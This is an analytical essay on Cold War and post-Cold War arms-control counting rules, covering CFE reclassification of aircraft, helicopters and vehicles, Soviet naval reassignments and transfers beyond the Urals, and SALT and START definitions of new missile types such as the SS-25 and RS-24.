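
Inspectors could examine the finished aircraft when the owner certified it as unarmed, but they could not watch the disarming. The owner could not refuse these inspections, and they did not use up the inspecting country's quota. If any party declared within 30 days that something was unclear, the aircraft still counted toward the limits until the parties resolved the matter and completed the reclassification. One suspicious government could therefore hold up a reclassification indefinitely, although the owner could take the dispute to the Joint Consultative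 Group. By contrast, the owner could block a decision about a new vehicle that was missing from the list of existing types.

### Recategorising attack helicopters

The only helicopters the treaty limited were attack helicopters, which it defines as those equipped with guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming and firing them. It divides these into specialised attack helicopters, designed mainly to use guided weapons, and multi-purpose attack helicopters, which can also do other jobs. Combat support helicopters do not count towards the limit, although they may have guns, bombs and unguided rockets.

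Some types, including the Soviet Mi-8 and Britain's Wessex, were on both the multi-purpose and the combat support lists. For these, the owner declared each helicopter's category according to its equipment. An Mi-8 with any of the specified guided-weapon equipment counted, and one without it usually did not.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* also allowed an owner to turn a multi-purpose attack helicopter into a combat support helicopter by removing the attachments for guided weapons and the associated aiming and fire-control systems, including the wiring. The owner could leave the other weapons in place. The maker's serial number had to be permanently stamped into a main structural part of the airframe so that inspectors could tell one helicopter from another. Notification and certification worked as they did for trainers, but the protocol did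 not limit how many helicopters an owner could convert.

Specialised attack helicopters could not be modified to fall outside the limits. An American Apache would still count even if its owner removed every missile fitting. The parties made one exception, which let the Soviet Union exclude up to 100 Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks in total if they had equipment for reconnaissance, for spotting targets, or for taking samples after a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. It still had to report them and let inspectors look inside.

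Any further Mi-24R or Mi-24K counted as an attack helicopter, whatever its equipment. Two identical helicopters could therefore have different legal status. This makes little sense as a definition, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* instead describes the exception as a special counting rule. Capping the exception also limited the gain from cheating. If the Soviet Union had secretly armed all the exempt helicopters, it would have gained at most 100 more attack helicopters, or 5 percent of its group's ceiling.

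### How the three procedures compare

The entries on reversal in this table are estimates based on the parts involved, because the treaty does not give times or costs.

| | MT-LB | Two-seat trainers | Multi-purpose attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner removes | Left-hand squad seats, with welded racks in their place | Weapon, aiming, reconnaissance and electronic warfare equipment | Equipment for guided weapons |
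| What remains | Armoured tractor | Unarmed aircraft | Helicopter that may have guns, bombs and unguided rockets |
| Ceiling on conversions | None | 550 per country | None |
| Outside check | Look through open doors during a site inspection | Inspection at certification, then possible checks inside | Inspection at certification, then possible checks inside |
| Work needed to reverse it | Cut the welds and refit the seats | Refit and rewire several systems | Refit and rewire the guided-weapon systems |

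The MT-LB was the easiest to restore and had the weakest check. Trainers needed the most work, and the result would usually have been an old aircraft of limited military value. Helicopters were more tempting to restore, since refitting one set of equipment would let them attack tanks with guided missiles again. Neither aircraft procedure required the owner to destroy the removed parts, so a government could have stored them. A government that refitted them mainly risked an inspector later opening a panel on an aircraft whose serial number was already on record.

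Three of the eleven entries in the U.S. State Department's 2011 list of Russian compliance problems concern ambulances or look-alikes, and none concerns a disarmed trainer or a converted helicopter. Stricter certification may be part of the reason. But it also takes much less effort to paint a red cross on a personnel carrier than to rearm a MiG, and armies had far more armoured vehicles than aircraft.

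## Tanks assigned to the navy and equipment moved east of the Urals

The Soviet Union also lowered its CFE totals without modifying any equipment. Before signing the treaty, it transferred combat aircraft and three army divisions to the navy, and moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. The other parties refused to accept the transfer of the divisions, and the dispute delayed ratification for months. Far more equipment had gone east of the Urals, but moving it had been legal, so the other parties could do much less about it.

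### Which aircraft counted

The Warsaw Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to preserve this lead, while NATO wanted equal ceilings. The two sides also disagreed about what a combat aircraft was. According to the treaty history at FAS, NATO proposed counting any aircraft capable of delivering munitions. The Eastern group wanted to define combat aircraft by mission, which would have excluded interceptors, which defend airspace against other aircraft, and combat aircraft used for training, because neither supported ground troops in an attack.

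An air force can change an aircraft's mission just by giving its pilots different orders, and an inspector would see no difference. NATO's negotiators worried that the other side could use the exclusions to hide combat aircraft legally.

The final definition mostly follows NATO's approach. It covers aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, as well as reconnaissance and other military versions of those aircraft, so it includes interceptors. The Eastern group did get an exemption for primary trainers, and it also got the procedure for disarming some two-seat aircraft.

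The treaty also set generous ceilings for aircraft. In September 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, said publicly that the treaty might have to leave aircraft out. By early October he and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed that a single country could have 5,150 aircraft, which reflected the Soviet high command's minimum needs. The ceiling for each group of countries, 6,800, was above NATO's total of 5,939, so only the Warsaw Pact had to make cuts.

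The dispute over naval aircraft was harder to settle. The Soviet Union had reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. It wanted them to offset NATO's carrier aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. NATO replied that a fighter assigned to the navy could still attack targets on land, and that the Soviet Union could reassign more of them.

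The negotiators compromised on a numerical limit without settling the principle. The *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990) left land-based naval aircraft out of the treaty's ceilings but capped them separately at 400 for any one state and 430 for each group. It excludes maritime patrol aircraft from this cap and bars states from permanently basing naval attack helicopters on land in the treaty area.

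In effect, the Soviet Union could have 5,550 combat aircraft instead of 5,150. But it could not keep all 500 reassigned aircraft in the navy or add to them later. The declaration is a political commitment and not legally binding, but the parties seem to have kept to it. In 2006, NATO's members reported that actual numbers were well below the caps and that no state permanently based naval attack helicopters on land (NATO 2006).

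### Three divisions join the navy

The parties exchanged data on their forces in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. The Soviet figures were much lower than in 1988, and US officials at first suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing. The Soviet Union had also declared fewer than 1,000 units and sites for inspection, although its chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600. According to the history at FAS, Soviet diplomats explained that they had moved much of the equipment beyond the Urals and that many support units no longer had equipment to inspect.

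Most of this suspicion faded. Shevardnadze had sent Baker similar figures in October, and by January 1991 US intelligence put the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000 items.

The longer dispute was about equipment that the Soviet Union disclosed but did not count. It had resubordinated three motorised rifle divisions, which are infantry divisions with armoured vehicles, to the naval infantry and a newly created coastal defence force. It also left out vehicles in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles, and in several smaller organisations. Altogether it left out more than 6,000 items. In February 1991 it agreed to count the equipment of DOSAAF, a state organisation for military training, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. That still left almost 5,500 items:

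| Holder | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The Soviet Union based its position on Article III, which contains the treaty's counting rules. Under this article, all equipment in the five categories counts if it is in the treaty area, with seven exemptions. None of them mentions the navy, coastal defence or civil defence, but the Soviet government claimed that the counting rules did not cover equipment in these organisations. The claim had some basis for the navy, because the governments had agreed in 1989 that the talks would not address naval forces. A State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States had demanded this exclusion (Los Angeles Times'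 *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*).

The 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, replied that neither the treaty's text nor the negotiating record supported the claim. In the American view set out in FAS's *Article III*, a state that wants to exclude equipment must prove that an exemption covers it.

The other 21 signatories had the better argument. Article III counts equipment by type and location, and the treaty area covers all of the parties' land territory in Europe. The naval aircraft declaration also counts against the Soviet reading, since the parties would hardly have needed it if all naval equipment was already outside the treaty. And a tank in a coastal barracks can drive inland regardless of which service its crew belongs to.

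The two naval forces had 3,738 tanks, vehicles and guns, about 6 percent of the ground equipment that the Soviet Union had declared. The other parties worried less about the number than about the precedent, which would have let any army avoid the ceilings by renaming its divisions. American officials disagreed about the motive. Some in the Pentagon saw it as petty cheating, while others thought the Soviet general staff wanted to force navies into the next round of talks, or to keep as much equipment as possible in Europe now that the Soviet Union was losing its allies as a buffer.

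In December 1990 the US negotiator, James Woolsey, went to Moscow, where the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to change the Soviet position and suggested that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. In February 1991 Baker said that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. The Soviet Union offered to make no more such transfers if the three divisions could stay in the naval infantry, but Western governments rejected the offer. At the end of May, General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, brought new proposals to Washington that became the basis of a settlement. Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that the US and Soviet governments were deciding between themselves a matter that concerned 22 nations.

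### The settlement of June 1991

*Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) is headed "Vienna, 14 June 1991". The FAS history places the conference in The Hague on 18 June, but the State Department's analysis matches the statement. The Soviet and US governments both wanted an arrangement that kept the Soviet Union within the treaty's limits and let each government keep its own reading of Article III. They had used a side statement before, for the Soviet Backfire bomber in SALT II.

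The statement capped the equipment of the coastal defence forces, the naval infantry and the Strategic Rocket Forces at the numbers in the table above.

It then made the Soviet Union offset whatever the two naval forces held by holding less elsewhere in the treaty area. The Soviet maximum was 13,150 tanks, so with 933 in the naval forces, the country could have 12,217 elsewhere. The Soviet total was therefore the same as if the naval tanks had counted toward the limit, but the marines and coastal troops could keep them.

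To reach these levels, the Soviet Union had to cut an extra 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It would destroy the artillery, and either destroy the tanks and 972 of the armoured vehicles or convert them to civilian use. The other 753 vehicles were MT-LBs, which it would turn into look-alikes by the usual procedure.

Half of the tanks, the artillery and the 972 armoured vehicles had to go through the treaty's reduction procedures inside the treaty area. The Soviet Union could move the other half east of the Urals if it destroyed or converted an equal number of items there. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, and when American lawyers pointed this out, the Soviet negotiators said it would be absurd to destroy half a tank. They agreed to 467, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

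The naval forces were exempt from routine inspections of declared sites but open to challenge inspections, in which another party asks to inspect an area that is not a declared site and the host may refuse. This was a real concession to the Soviets, although their negotiators said that systematic refusals would amount to rejecting the obligation to allow effective verification.

The Strategic Rocket Forces got better terms. Their 1,701 vehicles did not count toward the treaty's limits because they were considered to be for internal security, and the Soviet Union did not have to offset them. But the vehicles all had to be personnel carriers, and the force could have no tanks, artillery or other treaty-limited equipment. The United States found this easier to accept because it was worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became less stable.

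The treaty defines equipment "limited by the Treaty" as equipment subject to the numerical ceilings, so the Soviet Union would have conceded that the naval tanks counted if it had used that term for them. The statement instead refers to "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories", which identifies the kind of equipment without specifying whether the ceilings apply. The Soviet Union also promised "separate" information about the naval forces, in as much detail as for the army. The word "separate" let it maintain that these units were not part of its conventional armed forces.

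However, the Soviet Union conceded the general rule. Under Section VI of the statement, all equipment in the five categories that is based on land in the treaty area is subject to all the limits, "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the naval aircraft declaration says otherwise. Civil defence had no such exemption, so its 18 vehicles counted. Moving another division to the navy would not exempt the division's equipment from the limits.

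The other 21 signatories accepted the statement in identical replies. All the statements are legally binding and last as long as the treaty, but they are not part of it. Breaking one would not necessarily break the treaty, though it could give the other parties grounds to withdraw.

Russia and Ukraine inherited the obligation to make the extra reductions, which took years. By June 1998 Russia had completed just over half of them, according to Boese. The two countries had divided the Black Sea Fleet's equipment only in November 1997, and the US government expected the division to allow them to finish the reductions. Both were well below the caps on their naval infantry and coastal defence forces, which suggests that by then neither had much need for the extra allowance.

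### Equipment beyond the Urals

The Soviet government gave its own account of the equipment it had moved in a second document of 14 June 1991, the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). It covers the period from January 1989 to the signing of the treaty:

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
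| Of which given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
| Of which placed in storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 |
| Of which used for replacement and repair | 0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Beyond the Urals, to be destroyed or converted by 1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The total moved was 57,300 items, which fits reasonably well with the overall fall in Soviet holdings in the treaty area. A table of that fall in the FAS history, attributed to the 1991 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows armoured combat vehicles falling from 57,800 in July 1988 to 29,348 in November 1990, but gives the difference as 27,452. The correct difference is 28,452, which makes the total fall 77,910 items. The table lists all of these as transferred, but some had been destroyed, exported or converted.

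According to a US Senate report at FAS, the Soviet Union said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items, in addition to converting the 8,900 MT-LBs. With the 57,300 items beyond the Urals, the total is 77,100. This only roughly matches the fall, because the periods differ slightly and the fall also includes reassigned equipment that the Soviet Union had stopped counting.

Moving the equipment saved the Soviet Union from having to destroy it. Each state's reductions depended on what it had in the treaty area when it signed, so the Soviet Union had to cut almost 23,500 items. If the 57,300 items it had moved had still been in the area, it would have had to cut more than three times as many.

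Some of the equipment was moved because Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe and needed somewhere to put their tanks. But the Soviet Union could have scrapped the surplus, and instead it stored much of it just outside the treaty area. No party had signed the treaty at the time, so none was bound by its limits. The British government told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty" but was a cause for concern (Hansard (1991)).

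The other governments had known about the transfers before they signed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Washington had asked for a full account of the equipment while acknowledging that the treaty didn't cover it. A week before the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* urged Bush not to sign unless Moscow promised to destroy everything it had withdrawn since the talks began in March 1989. A treaty clause counting equipment from that date would have had a similar effect, but the Soviet Union would have had to agree to it.

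The Soviet pledge of June 1991 covered only 14,500 items, about a quarter of the number moved. The Soviet Union could choose any tanks, vehicles or guns it had east of the Urals, so it could scrap old equipment that had been in Siberia for decades and keep the newer arrivals. The pledge was not legally binding, and it gave the other parties no right to inspect. They would have to rely on "sufficient visible evidence", which meant wreckage left where satellites could photograph it.

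The Soviet Union also promised to store the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately rather than in sets for whole military units, so that a division could not collect everything it needed from one depot and return to Europe. This addressed the military danger more directly than the promise to destroy a certain number of items.

Russia took over the pledge and was slow to carry it out. Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not finish on time because of the cost. He added that the stored weapons were no threat because weather and lack of maintenance had made them useless. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. As FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* describes, Russia agreed to provide documents, display the weathered tanks with their hatches and engine covers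 open, and invite foreign experts to look at them at the experts' own expense.

NATO says that Russia had met the obligation by mid-2003, more than seven years after the original deadline. Its members say that about 20,000 items were disposed of east of the Urals.

### The exemptions in practice

Section VI closed off transfers to the navy but did not change the seven exemptions in Article III, which apply only "in a manner consistent with a State Party's normal practices". US government analysts thought, for example, that if a state had always used about 50 tanks for research and then claimed to be using 500, the other parties could reject the claim. A state that reports an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two consecutive annual data exchanges must explain itself to the Joint Consultative Group if another party asks.

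This test had a weakness after the Soviet Union broke up, because the analysts took "normal practices" to mean a state's practices before November 1990, and the new states had none. Ukraine reported no equipment awaiting export in 1992 and more than 700 items in 1997. Belarus reported almost 300 tanks awaiting export in 1996, then swapped almost 150 of them for tanks in its active units. According to Boese, the US government doubted that the Belarusian tanks were for export, but saw no sign that Ukraine was using its equipment as a reserve.

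The wording of the export exemption made such cases hard to judge. Equipment passing through the treaty area may stay for no more than seven days, but equipment awaiting export only has to be there "temporarily", so a government can plausibly say it is still looking for a buyer. In 2006 NATO's members still listed the export rule as an issue the parties had to resolve, along with the difference between industrial testing and research.

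The internal security exemption is the closest of the seven to the Soviet argument about the navy, because it depends on who holds the equipment. It covers organisations "designed and structured to perform in peacetime internal security functions", such as paramilitary police. Their personnel carriers, heavy armament vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters are exempt, as are up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per country. Their tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and specialised attack helicopters still count. A government could therefore keep personnel carriers out of the count by giving them to its interior ministry, but it could not do this with tanks.

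Russia had never included its Presidential Guard Regiment's equipment in its data, but the US government told Congress in 1998 that the treaty covered it. If the regiment was an ordinary military unit, all its treaty-limited equipment counted. If it was an internal security force, any tanks and artillery in it still counted, so Russia could not use this exemption to justify leaving them out.

It is less clear whether the regiment's infantry fighting vehicles count. Boese writes that they count even in an internal security force, but under the treaty they would count only if Russia's internal security forces had more than 1,000 of them in total. To apply that rule, the other parties would need to know whether the regiment was an internal security force and how many of these vehicles all such forces had.

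## When a modified missile counts as a new type

Engineers modernise missiles, so a treaty that freezes or limits types of missile needs a rule for how much a missile may change before it counts as a new type. The United States wrote four versions of this rule with the Soviet Union and later Russia between 1972 and 2010. How large a change they required depended mostly on whether a government would gain or lose by having its missile classed as new.

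### Light and heavy missiles in SALT I

The SALT I freeze included launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 km. The freeze would have been much less effective if either side could replace its small missiles with large ones that carried more warheads, so the agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. It did not define a heavy ICBM, because the Soviet negotiators would not agree to a definition.

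The two sides did agree on a limit for silos, the underground tubes that hold most ICBMs. Neither would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, which they took to mean an increase of more than 10 to 15 percent. They left it unclear whether a state could increase both depth and diameter at once. Making a silo 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume, while making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent, because volume rises with the square of the diameter. Doing both adds 52 percent.

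The US delegation also declared in a unilateral statement in May 1972 that the United States would regard an ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, which was the Soviet SS-11.

The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11s with the SS-19, which it began testing in 1973 and put into rebuilt SS-11 silos. The SS-19 had about twice the launch weight of the SS-11 and more than three times its throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry over a given distance, including warheads and the parts that release them. By the American standard it was clearly a heavy missile. When the United States complained in 1975, it had no agreed text to cite, because the Soviet Union had never accepted that standard and a unilateral statement does not bind the other side.

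### One new missile each under SALT II

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) supplied the missing definition of a heavy ICBM. An ICBM was heavy if its launch weight or throw-weight was greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed at signing. That missile was the Soviet SS-19, so it set the upper limit for light ICBMs, although the Americans had wanted to keep missiles of its size out of silos for light ICBMs.

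The treaty also settled the question about silos by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent, regardless of how a state divided the increase between width and depth. Making a silo 15 percent wider without deepening it increases its volume by about 32 percent.

SALT II went further than SALT I by limiting new designs. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, but the Soviet Union refused. The two sides settled on one new type of light ICBM each, which let the United States go ahead with its MX missile. Ralph Earle, who led the US delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

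To enforce even this, the treaty had to separate new missiles from improved old ones. It compared each ICBM with those that had flown by 1 May 1979. A missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages, if any stage used liquid instead of solid propellant or the reverse, or if it differed by more than 5 percent in any of these:

- length
- largest diameter
- launch weight
- throw-weight

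Decreases counted as well as increases, so a missile that was 6 percent shorter was also a new type. The treaty made an exception for missiles that were lighter only because they carried fewer warheads or decoys, with or without a reduction in fuel.

The permitted new missile could change during testing. But after its twenty-fifth launch, or its last launch before deployment if that came earlier, its owner had to keep it within 5 percent of the values it had reached. Otherwise a government could have tested one missile and then deployed a rather different one under the same name.

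### The SS-25

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 in 1982 and told the United States that this was its one permitted new type. In early 1983 it began testing another missile, the SS-25, which had a single warhead and travelled on a truck. The SS-25 was therefore legal only if it counted as a version of an older missile. The Soviet Union said it was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead ICBM from the 1960s.

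The US government rejected this. Its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted margin. In October 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accused the Soviet Union of an "unquestionable violation" of its assurances. A Soviet spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, replied that the Soviet Union had made no deployment that breached SALT II, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s and called each one a violation.

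Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, gave a more specific answer that month. He said the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. The Soviet Union did not publish the figures that would have settled the matter, so the United States had to rely on observations of test flights and on telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to the ground during a test.

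This was a weak basis for a 5 percent test. The SS-13 had first flown more than a decade before SALT II, when nobody was collecting data to find out whether a later missile was 4 or 6 percent larger, and the United States could not go back and measure those flights. US officials said Soviet encryption of telemetry was at its most extensive on the SS-25. SALT II banned such encryption only where it impeded verification, and the officials conceded that deciding when it did was a "judgment call".

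The Soviet claim that the SS-25 was an old type also brought the missile under another SALT II rule. The treaty required the warhead of some older types of single-warhead ICBM to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a state could not test a missile with one small warhead and later add more. The Reagan administration charged that the SS-25's warhead was too light, so on the American evidence the missile broke the treaty whether it was classified as an old type or a new one.

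### How an error in the baseline decides the result

The example below sets the American estimate of the SS-13's throw-weight at 100, so the agency's 50 percent figure puts the SS-25's at 150. The other rows show what would happen if the true values were different.

| Assumption | SS-13 | SS-25 | Increase | Result under SALT II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both American estimates are right | 100 | 150 | 50% | New type |
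| The SS-13 estimate is too low | 140 | 150 | 7.1% | New type |
| The SS-13 estimate is slightly lower still against the true value | 143 | 150 | 4.9% | Existing type |
| Both estimates are wrong, in opposite directions | 120 | 125 | 4.2% | Existing type |

The SS-25 is the same in the second and third rows. Only the figure for the old missile differs, by about 2 percent, and that difference changes the SS-25 from a violation to a permitted modernisation.

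In a close case, much smaller errors would be enough. Suppose a new missile has the same throw-weight as the old one, but the estimate for the old one may be 10 percent too high or too low. The new missile's throw-weight could then appear to be 11 percent greater or 9 percent smaller. Either result would make the missile count as a new type.

The SS-25 was not such a close case. For Akhromeyev to be right, the Americans must have greatly underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight or made sizeable errors about both missiles that suited their argument. That is possible with poor data, but not likely. The throw-weights that the Soviet Union declared for START I in 1991 also support the American side. They were 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, or two thirds more. START I measured throw-weight somewhat differently, but this could hardly account for the whole gap.

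The *START I Treaty* lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. Moscow's name for the SS-25, the RS-12M, still reflected its earlier argument that the missile was a modified SS-13, which the treaty lists as the RS-12.

### START I's definition

START I allowed any number of new types of light ICBM. Each existing type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and neither side could raise that number or test the missile with more. A new type received its own number, based on its flight tests, so a government that wanted more warheads on an existing missile now had a reason to change it slightly and declare it a new type.

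The definition, which is in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, requires a larger change for this reason. A new type of ICBM must differ from every previously declared type of ICBM in at least one of six respects, and the same applies separately to submarine-launched missiles:

- (a) the number of stages
- (b) the type of propellant in any stage
- (c) the launch weight, by 10 percent or more
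- (d) the length of the assembled missile without its front section, or the length of the first stage, by 10 percent or more
- (e) the diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more
- (f) the throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of 5 percent or more in the length of the first stage

Lengthening the front section, which contains the warheads, does not make a missile a new type. A new type need not differ from every earlier type in the same way. It could have more stages than one earlier type and a wider first stage than another. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the aim was to make a state do significant engineering work and flight-testing before it could claim a new type.

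George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the throw-weight test, one of the last points to be settled, in London on 17 July 1991, two weeks before they signed the treaty. Under this test, the successor to a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and an 8-metre first stage must have a throw-weight of at least 1,210 kg and a first stage of at least 8.4 metres or at most 7.6 metres to count as a new type.

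The change in length matters because a government can increase a missile's recorded throw-weight more easily than it can rebuild a rocket motor. It could simply test the same missile with a heavier load over a shorter distance. The negotiators had in mind the SS-25, which had already carried its maximum load more than 10,000 km, the shortest distance the rules would otherwise have accepted. To qualify as a new type based on throw-weight compared with the SS-25, a missile therefore had to fly at least 11,000 km, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. The state also had to compare both throw-weight and length with the same earlier missile, so it could not pick a light one for the first comparison and a short one for the second.

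A separate rule covered modifications too small to make a missile a new type. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* barred either side from increasing the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent. To exceed that limit, a state had to build a missile that qualified as a new type.

### Fixing the baseline

START I dealt with the problem of the SS-13 mainly by having both governments declare technical data for every type. They kept the data on missiles they later retired, partly to compare future designs with them. If a government claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch weight, the other side could weigh the old and new missiles or determine their weights by another agreed method. The treaty also banned encrypting telemetry, with limited exceptions.

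Throw-weight was still hard to determine exactly. Governments declared it to the nearest 50 kg, so rounding could shift the figure by up to 25 kg. For a missile with a throw-weight of 600 kg, like the SS-13, that is about 4 percent, nearly the whole SALT II margin. A rounding error of that size matters much less in a test that requires a 21 percent change.

The two sides also disagreed about what to weigh. On most missiles with several warheads, a separate device manoeuvres and releases them after the last stage has finished. On some, the last stage does this itself, and its weight then counts toward the throw-weight. The United States thought the Soviet SS-N-23, a submarine missile, worked this way, but shortly before the signing the Soviet Union insisted that it did not. The Americans accepted the Soviet figure for the missile's throw-weight but reserved the right to contest the same method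 on any later missile.

If the parties disputed the throw-weight of a new type, the owner's figure applied until they resolved the dispute in their consultative body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. This favoured the owner, whereas under the CFE rule for disarmed trainers, a disputed aircraft continued to count towards the treaty's limit. The owner had some reason not to exaggerate a missile's throw-weight, because START I also limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes.

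### The line for heavy missiles

START I replaced SALT II's description of a heavy missile with numbers. An ICBM is heavy if its launch weight is more than 106,000 kg or its throw-weight is more than 4,350 kg. Both figures come from the data for the SS-19, so the threshold did not change, but the two sides no longer had to determine which missile was the heaviest light one in 1979.

The treaty banned new types of heavy ICBM, heavy submarine-launched missiles, and mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. It let the Soviet Union keep 154 deployed heavy ICBMs, half of its SS-18 force, but banned any increase in their launch weight or throw-weight.

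A missile just below the threshold could weigh 105 tonnes and carry more than 4 tonnes of payload, over four times as much as an SS-25. The threshold was useful mainly because the SS-18 was far above it and no missile in service was just above it, where there could have been a dispute. The SS-18 had about twice the throw-weight of the SS-19.

### The RS-24 Yars

The rule on warheads mattered most for Russia's Topol-M, a descendant of the SS-25. Russia had declared the Topol-M with one warhead, so under START I it could not raise that number or test the missile with more than one. In May 2007 Russia flew the RS-24 Yars, a similar missile that carries several warheads. The treaty allowed this test if the RS-24 was a new type, but not if it was a Topol-M with a new front section.

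In the 1980s Moscow had argued that a missile was only a version of an existing type, but now it needed one to count as a new type. Some American critics suspected that the two missiles were too alike for that. Their resemblance in photographs does not settle the matter, because a 5 percent difference in the diameter of the first stage would be enough, which is under 10 cm on a missile less than 2 metres wide. There does not seem to be a public record of which of the six criteria Russia relied on, so outsiders cannot check the claim properly.

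START I gave some protection against governments using a new type to get a low warhead count for a missile with obvious room for more. It set a minimum count equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and a 100 kg warhead, the result is 4.8, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner had tested it with one.

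The treaty also exempted prototypes from its main limits. A new missile remained a prototype until its owner deployed launchers for it or flew it more than 20 times. Russia deployed the RS-24 only after START I expired. New START then listed it separately from the Topol-M, which in practice ended the legal argument.

### Smaller margins in New START

New START kept the idea of a new type but changed the thresholds again:

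| Property | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant | Any change | Any change | Any change |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more | Not used |
| Length of missile | More than 5% | 10% or more, without front section | More than 3%, without front section |
| Length of first stage | Not used | 10% or more | More than 3% |
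| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, first stage | More than 3%, first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | Increase of 21% or more, with a 5% change in first-stage length | Not used |

New START could use smaller margins because less depended on whether a missile counted as new. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of assigning a number to the whole type. Russia could therefore put more warheads on an existing missile if it stayed within its total limit, and it had little to gain from calling the missile new. Classifying a missile as new mainly meant that its owner had to report it and show it to the other side, so smaller margins led to more disclosure.

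START I had used a 3 percent threshold for a similar purpose. If a missile differed from others of its type by more than 3 percent, but not by enough to count as a new type, it was a "variant" and its owner had to declare it.

The two remaining measurements, length and diameter, are the ones an inspector can check with a tape measure. New START had no special limit on heavy missiles or throw-weight, so the parties no longer needed to agree on how to calculate throw-weight.

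### New kinds of strategic arms

A new type is another version of something a treaty already defines, such as an ICBM. START I's negotiators also expected weapons that would fit none of the treaty's definitions, and they called these "new kinds of strategic offensive arms." Either side could ask the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to consider how the treaty applied to such a weapon, even if the owner had not reported it as new. The treaty did not ban these weapons or count them automatically.

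The clause guaranteed only a discussion, since the commission needed both sides' agreement and the clause did not require the owner to stop work while they talked. New START has a similar clause, which lets a party raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission when it believes a new kind of weapon is emerging.

A rocket launches a boost-glide vehicle, which then uses aerodynamic lift to glide through the atmosphere toward its target. Both START treaties define a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path, like that of a thrown stone, for most of its flight. A weapon that glides most of the way may therefore fall outside the definition, although it can travel as far as a ballistic missile and carry the same warhead.

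START I, signed in 1991, banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft if they had a range of more than 600 km, but an agreed statement exempted weapons that glide for any part of their flight. The US analysts thought that such weapons might be new kinds of strategic arms, depending on their design. The two governments foresaw these weapons but did not settle whether they counted as a new kind.

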